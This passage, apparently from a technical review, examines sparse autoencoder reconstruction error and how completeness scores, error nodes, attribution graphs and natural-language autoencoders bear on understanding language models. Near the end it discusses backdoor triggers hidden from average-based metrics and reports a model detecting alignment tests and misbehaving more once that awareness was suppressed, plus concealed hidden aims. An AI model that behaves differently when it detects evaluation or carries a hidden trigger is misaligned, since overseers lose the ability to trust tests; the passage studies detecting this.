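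The missing variance therefore came largely from the linear part, as the rare-feature account predicts. Some of the gain may not come from medical concepts, though. Most of the training text consists of exam questions in a uniform format, and a dictionary can reduce its error a lot by learning that format. A nonlinear error also remained, so the results do not support O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires. They report a higher nonlinear FVU than for Gemma Scope, and because FVU is a share of the activation's total variance, the nonlinear error would have grown in absolute terms too.

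Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on artificial data learned the most common features and missed the rest. More specialised training changes which features are common but doesn't remove this difficulty.

**Curved and multidimensional concepts.** Some concepts vary continuously. The days of the week form a loop in a model's activations, and colours form a curved surface. Suppose a concept lies on a circle and the dictionary can use only one direction at a time. With 8 evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point is 22.5 degrees from the nearest one, and the reconstruction misses 15% of its squared length. With 80 directions it misses 0.15%. But on a curved surface with 20 dimensions, spacing the directions ten times as closely would take about 10^20 times as many, so the error would appear to stop falling at any feasible dictionary size.

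Using several directions at once helps, but only up to a point. A d-dimensional surface can bend into up to d(d + 1)/2 further dimensions, so a sparse sum may need d + d(d + 1)/2 active features to follow it even in a small neighbourhood. For d = 15, that is 135 features. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) estimated d at between 15 and 26 for the six Gemma 2 layers with enough dictionary sizes to fit a floor, and used 50 active features as their reference point.

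In each of the two Gemma models, the three fitted floors were in the same order as the layers' dimension and curvature. This is weak evidence, since the orders would match in both models by chance 1 time in 36. The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries also had the least training relative to their size, which can flatten the curve as a floor would.

Zaher and colleagues ran a more informative test on artificial data. They made 150 surfaces with independently chosen dimension and curvature, and trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 directions and 32 active features. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. For surfaces with at least 7 dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell with dictionary size, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest size, and dimension explained 23%.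 Noise could not have caused this error, so noise is not the only possible cause of an error floor. Zaher and colleagues argue at one point that the error from curvature would remain even with an infinitely large dictionary, which conflicts with the argument about one entry per activation. In their conclusion, they claim only that a larger dictionary reduces this error slowly.

Real SAEs handle curved concepts awkwardly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For several curved concepts, they added features one at a time and measured how well the chosen features reconstructed each concept. Accuracy levelled off only after they had added far more features than the concept has dimensions. For the concept of calendar years, most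 of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, which fire every ten years, and others for the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues analyzed what the SAEs reconstructed and did not measure the residual. An SAE with low error must have preserved the concept's shape, even if it spread the concept over many features. The study therefore shows that curved concepts exist and use up many features, but not that they make up the unexplained variance.

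Using up features in this way could connect the two kinds of dark matter. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as distributing a fixed number of features among concepts. If covering a common curved concept more finely keeps reducing the loss, training may do that instead of learning a rare concept. Suppose the error on a curved concept given n features falls as n^(−β). When β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size. When β is smaller than α, the number grows only as the (1 + β)/(1 + α) power of that size. In one simulation where β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, and nearly all the remaining features went to a single curved concept.

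Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this, and their best evidence suggests that they may not. On artificial spheres where every point had the same length, SAEs could keep reducing the loss as features were added, up to at least 10,000. When the points also varied in length, as they would for a concept that can be weak or strong, the SAEs stopped improving after about two features per dimension. Real SAEs that covered curved concepts finely would have many nearly parallel directions. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they checked, only 10 to 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97, and in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired.

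**Errors made by the SAE.** The gradient pursuit results limit how much of the nonlinear error can come from the encoder, but not how much can come from the decoder, because the search kept the learned directions fixed. If an SAE has merged two features that often occur together, it has no correct direction to choose when one occurs alone, however good its encoder is. As noted earlier, a correction along only two directions recovers more than half of the available improvement in splice cost, which suggests that some of the error is simple. In that case, the nonlinear error that stays constant as dictionaries grow would be a flaw in how SAEs are trained, and a better method could remove it without finding new concepts.

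The nonlinear error is probably not all noise that the model ignores. Such noise would explain both the floor and the near-constant error, and nobody would need to interpret it, but adding it back in the splicing test should not have restored any performance. Adding the nonlinear error back restored about as much as its size predicted. Some of the residual may still be noise, since the test measured only the combined effect of everything in each part.

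A component that looks irregular is not necessarily noise. In the same notes as the argument about rare features, Anthropic describes how a curved concept may have a clean shape in its first few principal components and small ripples in many others. The vectors for neighbouring points on the curve are nearly parallel, and the ripples may be what allows the model to tell them apart. An analyst who discarded the ripples as noise would lose part of the model's representation of the concept.

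## Whether the model uses the residual

Splicing makes a model's predictions worse, and adding the residual back repairs them. The residual may therefore hold information that later layers use. But later layers might also work less well when an activation is moved from its usual position, whatever the missing part contained. The simplest way to separate these explanations is to compare the effect of the residual with that of a random error of the same length.

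### Random errors of the same length

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with randomly chosen vectors at the same distance from the original activation. Gurnee substituted each for the original, one layer at a time, ran the rest of the model, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions over 2 million tokens. If only the size of an error mattered, the two substitutions would change the predictions equally.

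In the residual stream (not to be confused with the residual), the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. The increase in loss was larger by a similar factor. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length barely changed the predictions, so shrinkage was not the cause. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the reconstruction still changed the predictions more than twice as much as the random vector, so the cause was not errors building up from token to token either.

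The gap varied by token, though. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random vector, while others did far more. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, reconstructions did only 0.9 to 1.7 times as much damage as random vectors.

Gurnee called the errors pathological but also raised a doubt about the control. The random vectors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, but real ones use only 500 and the later layers ignore the rest. About half of a random error's squared length then falls in dimensions that don't matter. If the reconstruction stays within the 500 useful dimensions, so does the residual, and all of its squared length matters. For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the error's length, so the residual would raise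 it about twice as much without being special in any way. This effect would explain a ratio of 4.5 only if the model used about 220 of the 1,000 dimensions.

### A baseline shaped like real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found evidence for this doubt in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, although they did not test SAE residuals. When they pushed GPT-2's activations in random directions, the output changed much less if the directions were drawn uniformly than if they were drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations. They also found that real activations sit on plateaus, where rotating an activation barely changes the predictions until the angle reaches about 40 degrees. Randomly generated activations had no such plateaus.

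Their baseline also had a flaw, which Lee and Heimersheim (2024) identified in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. It moved the activation x towards a random target t, along the direction t − x. The −x term weakens the original activation while the t term adds something new. For example, if x is (10, 0) and t is (0, 10), moving halfway gives (5, 5), which halves the original signal. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction does not necessarily weaken the original activation in this way.

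Lee and Heimersheim therefore moved x along the difference between two other activations. If activations are weighted sums of concept directions, so is this difference, and each direction's weight is the gap between its scores in the two activations. Moving x along this difference changed the output less than moving it in directions that contained −x. The results were similar whether the two activations were real or randomly generated with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

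Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. The evenly distributed random vectors again caused much less KL divergence than the SAE reconstructions, but most of the difference disappeared with the new baseline. At layer 6, reconstructions from SAEs of different sparsities caused nearly the same KL divergence as the baseline. Results at other layers still varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

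SAE errors are therefore not unusually harmful for their size, but this does not make them harmless. If later layers ignored the residual, removing it would do much less damage than a realistic error of the same length, but at layer 6 the damage was about equal.

The residual comes close to being ignorable for the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on the model's output. When Lee and Heimersheim stretched these residuals to a range of lengths, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are on average about 82 apart.

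Newer experiments make it harder to choose the right baseline. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) computes directions as the difference between average activations for two kinds of text, such as English and Mandarin. In Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, pushing activations along these directions had a much stronger effect than pushing them along SAE features or random directions. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* reports that six models also responded more strongly to such directions than to mixtures of them.

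By this reasoning, a residual made of one missing concept should do more damage than Lee and Heimersheim's mixtures, and a residual made of many small pieces should do about as much. The match at layer 6 fits the second case better. But random noise with the right covariance also did about as much damage, so the match cannot show whether the model uses the pieces.

### Error nodes in circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the residual in the circuit. They wrote the activation at each attention output, MLP output and layer of the residual stream as a sum of SAE features plus the residual. They treated every feature and every residual as a node in one graph of the model's computation. The graph reproduces the model exactly because the features and the residual add up to the whole activation.

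Their task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. To find the nodes that matter, Marks and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They ran the model on one sentence, gave a single node the value it has in the other, and recorded how far the preference between the two verbs moved. In practice they estimated these effects from gradients, since there are too many nodes to test one by one. The nodes with the largest effects form the circuit, and its faithfulness is

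[m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

where m is the average preference for one verb over the other. For m(empty), every node is fixed at its average value. For m(circuit), only the nodes outside the circuit are.

About 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B accounted for most of the performance. Explaining half of it took about 1,500 individual neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. But when Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance fell sharply, and adding more features to the circuit did not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less.

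The comparison between error nodes and feature nodes is uneven because a feature node holds one number, while a residual-stream error node in Gemma-2-2B holds 2,304. In the reverse test, Marks and colleagues kept every error node and removed only a few features from the circuit, which eliminated the model's performance. On this task, therefore, neither the features nor the residuals were enough alone.

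*What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a write-up of an AI Safety Camp project, repeated the work on Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs. Removing the residual-stream error nodes again destroyed the model's performance on the task.

The project also found that average faithfulness can be misleading. The formula divides by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit, which can be tiny when the model is unsure of the answer. If the preference is 0.3 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 0.9 for the circuit under study, faithfulness is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. When the project kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model was confident, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the others, which the average doesn't show.

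The team hypothesizes that error nodes hold intermediate steps of the computation. Several layers may build one feature together, each adding a part, which Anthropic calls cross-layer superposition. Between those layers, the activation holds an unfinished result that may match no complete feature. An SAE trained at that point could miss this result, leaving it in the residual.

### Keeping the activation realistic

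A commenter on the project suggested a less interesting explanation. Removing an error node leaves only the reconstruction, which may be unlike any activation the later layers normally receive. Those layers might then fail because the input is unusual, even if the residual contained no information they use.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) assembled artificial activations from SAE features and matched some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. The artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real activations, which are regions where small changes barely affect the model's output. A model may therefore tolerate small errors less well when it runs on a reconstruction.

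The paired sentences provide a test of the suggestion that the residual only keeps the activation realistic. Suppose the model reads "The girl that the assistants hate", but an error node takes its value from "The girls that the assistants hate". If the suggestion is right, the swapped value should work as well as the original, because the sentences are almost identical. In the project's experiments, the swap made the model more likely to choose the verb that fits the other sentence, so the error nodes must carry some information about the subject.

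The commenter agreed that this makes the realism explanation much weaker, though both effects may be present. The exchange did not settle whether the information is in the linear or the nonlinear part of the residual. Both parts helped in the splicing test by Engels and colleagues, so there is no strong reason to expect the information to be in only one.

### Replacing every MLP

Circuits for one grammatical task cover a small part of what a model does. Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, built a substitute for most of the model using transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input. Their version is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The resulting replacement model uses these predictions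 in place of every MLP and keeps the original attention layers.

The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

With an error of 11.5%, the 18-layer replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average text because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the original model predicted the correct token but gave it a probability below 80%.

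Errors that build up across layers explain part of the gap. The CLT learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its features read a residual stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers. Suppose that every layer adds an error of length 0.1, always in the same direction, and enlarges the error it receives by a tenth. The error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.21 after two and 4.05 after 17, the number of MLPs in the 18-layer model. If the errors pointed in unrelated directions and no layer enlarged them, the total would be about 0.41. A low splice cost at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changing every layer at once.

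To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the CLT's errors by adding whatever it missed at each layer and token as a constant. If an MLP outputs (5, 1) and the CLT predicts (4, 1), the constant is (1, 0). They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise its activations. The resulting local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. This match is no evidence that the features explain the output, because the constants would produce it even if the features were useless.

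### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues draw the local replacement model as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens and the error nodes, which stand for the added constants. An arrow's weight is how much one node contributes to another. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, since nothing in the graph explains their values.

The graph's score uses the absolute value of every weight, rescaled so that the weights entering each node add up to 1. For example, in one chain the prompt activates feature F1, F1 activates feature F2, and F2 produces the output. An error node also feeds each step.

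| Node | Share of input from the chain | Share from an error node | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.675 |
| F2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Output | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |

F2's influence is the 0.90 that it supplies to the output, and F1's is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt through features. Here it is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54. The graph's completeness score, which is unrelated to the score of Yeh and colleagues, gives partial credit. It averages the explained shares of input and weights each node by its influence on the output:

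(0.80 × 0.675 + 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 1) / (0.675 + 0.90 + 1) = 0.82.

The difference between the completeness and replacement scores grows with the length of the chain. With ten steps that each get 10% of their input from an error node, completeness is 0.90 and the replacement score is 0.35.

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for one example, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". They compare the CLT with per-layer transcoders, each trained on a single layer, that together have as many features as the CLT.

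| Replacement for the MLPs | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The explained share of each node's input is almost the same for the CLT (0.80) and per-layer transcoders (0.78), so the difference in replacement scores probably comes from the length of the paths. On another prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising 0.80 to the power 2.3 gives 0.60, and raising 0.78 to the power 3.7 gives 0.40, both close to the replacement scores in the table. The agreement may be partly luck, because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

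Other prompts produce much worse graphs. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph did not show where the features behind the refusal came from.

The graph a person reads is also less complete than the full one. Full graphs are too large to inspect, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes with the least influence and count them as errors. On a prompt that ends in an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Their default setting left 55 nodes, which scored 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes scored 0.58.

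Taking absolute values can make an error node look less important than it is. Suppose a feature receives +5 from other features and −4 from an error node, for a total of 1. The error node's share of the absolute total is 4/9, or 44%, but removing it would multiply the feature's total input by five.

The scores also leave out attention. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, Haiku answers "B" when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the correct option's letter. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, and this omission doesn't lower either score.

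### Exact reconstruction through the wrong steps

Even a graph without error nodes could describe the wrong computation. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a CLT with zero error on its training data might still have learned a different function from the model's. A CLT can also skip steps in the model's computation, because its features can write to any later layer.

Suppose a model has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. Its first layer computes e, which is 1 when a and b are both 1. Its second layer computes the output, which is 1 when e and c are both 1. A faithful CLT has a first-layer feature for e and a second-layer feature that reads e and c.

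Another CLT also reproduces both layers exactly on all eight possible inputs, using two first-layer features. One fires when all three inputs are 1, and writes both e and the output. The other fires when a and b are 1 and c is 0, and writes only e. When all three inputs are 1, this CLT has one active feature while the faithful CLT has two, so a training penalty on active features favours this one. Its graph has no error nodes and both of its scores are 1, but the graph has no arrow from e to the output.

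Something similar may happen in real models. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model outputs "Denmark". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the CLT merges into features at the first layer. This simplification is useful if the layers only amplify the same concept. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The CLT's graph omits this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful here if the original model works this way.

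They hope to reduce the problem by training on varied text and by requiring the CLT to match the MLP output at every layer, not just the model's final output. In the example with three inputs, neither precaution removes the shortcut, because it matches both layers on every possible input. These precautions therefore can't rule out a skipped step.

A better test is to change the original model and check whether the graph predicts the result. Setting e to 0 in the three-input model always makes the output 0, whereas the shortcut's graph predicts no change. Ameisen and colleagues ran this kind of test on 20 prompts by switching off features one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured in the original model.

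This is good evidence that the graphs are broadly right, but only the indirect effects are a real check, because with attention frozen, changing a feature is almost certain to affect the features it feeds directly. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, rather than switch them off, to change an output noticeably. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

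They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew over the following layers. It probably contributes that the error constants stay fixed when a feature changes, although the part of the activation they stand for would change in the original model. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but their responses were slightly less faithful in direction and further off in size.

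Another check is to apply the method to a behaviour that researchers already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT on GPT-2 small, which matched 59% of tokens. The test prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number greater than 11. Earlier work had found MLP neurons in GPT-2 small that, for any starting year, promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

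The CLT found related features, but many worked differently. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" promoted years above about 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones and fired on phrases that set up an opposite, such as "pros and cons".

The test may cause some of the mismatch. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt and measured each one's effect on the output separately, while the known neurons came from many prompts. Choosing features across many starting years might remove some of the irrelevant ones.

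## What a completeness score supports about understanding a model

Suppose a set of concepts scores 95% on one of these measures, and someone concludes that people understand 95% of the model. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The percentage measures a share of the model's computation.
2. People understand the concepts themselves.
3. The test inputs represent the cases that matter.
4. The unexplained 5% is spread evenly and holds nothing special.

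A small program shows how easily such a conclusion can go wrong. It uses three tests to decide whether a year is a leap year. The year must be divisible by 4 and, if it is divisible by 100, also by 400. The explanation "divisible by 4" matches the program in 397 of any 400 consecutive years. Always answering "no" matches it in 303, so with that baseline the completeness score is (397 − 303) / (400 − 303) = 0.97.

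### A share of the score and a share of the computation

The observer has a score of 97% but knows only one of the three tests, or 33%. We could also count how many times the program runs each test. It checks all 400 years for divisibility by 4, the 100 that pass for divisibility by 100, and the 4 that pass again for divisibility by 400. The explanation covers 400 of these 504 checks, or 79%. All three percentages are correct, but none is obviously the share of the program that the observer understands.

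A large network has even more things to count, such as weights, features, layers or nats of loss. One SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on recovered loss and 10% on equivalent training compute. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite the 10% figure as evidence that reconstruction errors are still too high.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team raised a more basic doubt in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, an essay from December 2025. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that recovered more loss at a given sparsity. In hindsight, the team was unsure how to interpret that gain. A perfect reconstruction would be excellent, but the team did not know how small a nonzero error had to be, or what reducing it would allow anyone to do.

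A completeness score is better used to refute an account of a model or rank two rival accounts than to measure how much of the model we understand. A correct account of the leap-year program would match its output every time, so three mismatches prove that the observer has missed something. A perfect score still wouldn't confirm an account, because a list of 400 memorised answers would also match every time without containing any of the program's three tests.

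### From concepts to written descriptions

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. Variance explained and the increase in loss when reconstructed activations are spliced into the model test only the decomposition. Each direction in a dictionary is a list of numbers, so readers rely on a label such as "legal language" to understand it. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations very well even if its labels are misleading.

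Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured how much of a model's performance remains when natural-language descriptions of features replace part of its computation. They trained a transcoder on the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features and 32 active per token. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature after seeing passages in which it was active. Paulo and Belrose then replaced the transcoder's encoder with Llama 3 8B, which read each description along with a piece of text and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. The transcoder's decoder turned these ratings into an MLP output, which the rest of Pythia used to make its predictions.

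Llama rated far too many features as active. Paulo and Belrose corrected this by adjusting each feature's ratings to match the distribution of its true scores. The table compares the resulting loss with that of Pythia checkpoints saved earlier in training.

| What supplies the MLP's output | Share of training data at which a checkpoint has about the same loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder | 25% |
| Transcoder, with every score predicted from a description | 10–15% |
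| Nothing (the output is set to zero) | 10–15% |

The descriptions of all 32,768 features thus contributed almost nothing to the model's performance. A predictor that ignored them and rated every feature inactive would have done only slightly worse. Replacing a random subset of the features with predictions from their descriptions hurt performance more than setting the output to zero, and without the adjustment the loss was as high as a barely trained model's. The same experiment on a residual-stream SAE gave similar results.

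The main cause is that features are rarely active, with only about one in a thousand active on a given token. Suppose the predictor catches all 32 active features and wrongly flags just 1% of the inactive ones. It then flags 327 inactive features too, so only 9% of the features it flags are active. In the experiment, the predictor wrongly flagged about 20% of the inactive features, or roughly 6,500 per token. To keep false alarms down to 32, it would have to classify about 99.9% of the inactive features correctly. Adjusting the ratings removed many false alarms, but it also set many correct ratings to zero.

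A label can therefore fit nearly every passage a person checks and still be too vague to replace its feature. The experiment was a harsh test, though, because the predictor was a small model, each description was a single sentence, and the adjustment relied on only 10,000 texts. With a better estimate of the distribution, the rewritten model did better than one with the MLP's output set to zero. Replacing the features with the best-scoring descriptions also degraded the model less than replacing randomly chosen ones. Longer descriptions and stronger models would probably do better, but the result shows that a high score for the dictionary doesn't guarantee good descriptions.

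### Rebuilding an activation from a paragraph

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a whole activation in words, without a dictionary. The method starts from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives the description and outputs an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the output activation close to the original. Anthropic's plain-language account of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

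Šekrst and Geld (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructions explained about 60 to 80% of the variance for three Claude models. Each autoencoder covers a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

The reconstructor is a learned recovery map that takes the description in place of concept scores, so it has the same weakness as other learned maps. The text can hold information that its words don't convey to a reader. In the extreme case, the verbaliser would quote the prompt. The reconstructor contains the model's own early layers, so it could recompute the activation from the quotation and explain nearly all the variance, while the reader would learn nothing about the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported no such collapse. To keep the text readable, they began training from summaries written by Claude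 and penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose the description is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false one would not lower the score.

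In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitoring model scored the true description of an activation against eight descriptions of other activations for each of 40 conversations. The true description scored better in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were instead fluent descriptions that falsified one, two or four of its claims, the true description scored better in only 56 to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The descriptions were excellent for identifying the right activation but poor for separating true claims about it from false ones.

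Better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring more truthful descriptions either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing a true claim about the text raised the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. Training should therefore discourage false claims, but the effect was noisy and the rate of false claims stayed flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models that explanations became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour as training went on, but also gained more unsupported details.

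Chen attributes part of this to rewarding a single best guess of the activation. Suppose one description fits the activations −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits 0 half the time and −1.41 or +1.41 a quarter of the time each. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Chen instead models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description, which kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

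Bazzani and Mossing's *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested the method on auditing tasks, such as noticing that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up without saying so. Performance rose on every task early in training, but longer training could lower it on some tasks.

The strongest evidence for the descriptions comes from editing them. Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned that plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "mouse", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that the description pointed to a state the model used, but say the intervention showed this. They add that a false description equally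 close to the right activation would have reconstructed it just as well.

### One token in a million

If the observer of the leap-year program had tested the explanation only on the years 1901 to 2099, it would have matched the program every time, because the only century year in that range, 2000, is a leap year. The score would have been perfect even though the explanation is wrong about 1900 and 2100.

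Now suppose that a certain token triggers some behaviour in a language model, and that this token occurs once in a million tokens of text. The dictionary lacks the concept behind the behaviour. When the model reaches the trigger, splicing in the reconstruction costs 10 nats, enough to cut the probability of the right next token from 0.9 to 0.00004. The behaviour has vanished from the spliced model, but the average loss has risen by only

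10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats.

The smallest splice cost among Delisle and Tan's nine standard SAEs was 0.08 nats, 8,000 times as large. The other measures are just as insensitive. If the activation at the trigger had typical variance, losing all of it would lower variance explained by about 0.0001 percentage points. Recovered accuracy would change by one answer in a million.

An effect of 0.00001 nats is hard to detect even by averaging over more text. If the change in loss from splicing has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats across tokens, the standard error of the average over N tokens is 0.5/√N. With 2.5 billion tokens, the standard error is still 0.00001 nats, as large as the effect.

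Inspecting individual tokens takes much less data. A sample of three million tokens has a 95% chance of containing the trigger at least once, and a token that loses 10 nats would stand near the top of a list ranked by loss. Likewise, if a sample of N tokens contains no failure of this size, we can be 95% confident that such failures occur at a rate below 3/N. Delisle and Tan's 18,000 predictions per model would have had less than a 2% chance of including the trigger.

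The best reply to the objection is therefore to search for the worst cases as well as compute the average, and to score dangerous kinds of input separately. This works only if the test text includes whatever triggers the dangerous behavior. Someone who planted a backdoor in a model would choose a trigger phrase that almost never appears in ordinary text, but could type it as often as they liked. An SAE trained on ordinary text would also be unlikely to have a feature for that phrase.

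Test inputs can also be unrepresentative because the model recognises them as tests. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on Anthropic's alignment tests. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it took the most ethical action when it did. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. DeepMind's team thinks it possible but unlikely that the direction contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused the increase. A set of concepts that fully explained the answers on the original tests would have explained only how the model acts when it detects a test.

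### A concept that is there and nothing else that is

An average also does not show how the unexplained part is distributed. The standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B raised the loss by an average of 0.089 nats per token. The loss might have risen by 0.089 nats on every token, or by 10 nats on one token in 112 and not at all on the rest. In the leap-year program, all the errors fall on century years, and the explanation is wrong for three quarters of those.

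In practice, residuals are unevenly distributed. Large and small SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly, and circuits for subject-verb agreement largely stop working when their error nodes are removed.

Researchers can train a linear classifier on the residual to search for a concept that the dictionary missed. If the classifier could detect deceptive answers, for example, they would know that the dictionary had missed something about deception. But the classifier needs labelled examples, so this method can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of.

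The four premises matter much more for some claims than for others. Showing that a model represents a concept on some input requires a good detector for the concept and an experiment in which changing the concept changes the output. The rest of the activation is irrelevant to that claim, so a dictionary that explained only 30% of the variance could provide the evidence. Showing that no other concept affects the output requires accounting for everything the later layers use, on every input that matters.

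Detectors have the same asymmetry. In its 2024 notes, Anthropic distinguishes a feature's specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires, from its sensitivity, the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. (Paulo and Belrose use "specificity" differently, for the share of inactive features that a predictor correctly rates as inactive.) Specificity is easier to check, because a person can read the passages where the feature fires. Measuring sensitivity requires finding the concept wherever it occurs in a large body of text. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets for four concepts, but even that many contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure its feature's sensitivity. Sensitivity would be similarly hard to measure for a rare and dangerous concept.

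Suppose a model pursues a hidden aim on 1% of inputs, and one feature fires on 70% of those inputs and on no others. If the feature fires, the model is certainly pursuing the aim. If it doesn't fire, the probability of the aim falls only from 1% to 0.3%. Without any feature for the aim, the probability would stay at 1%.

### Evidence from concepts in a safety audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model sometimes interpreted a situation as a test without saying so. They also helped to explain why early versions had treated an English-speaking user as Russian. The cause was training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

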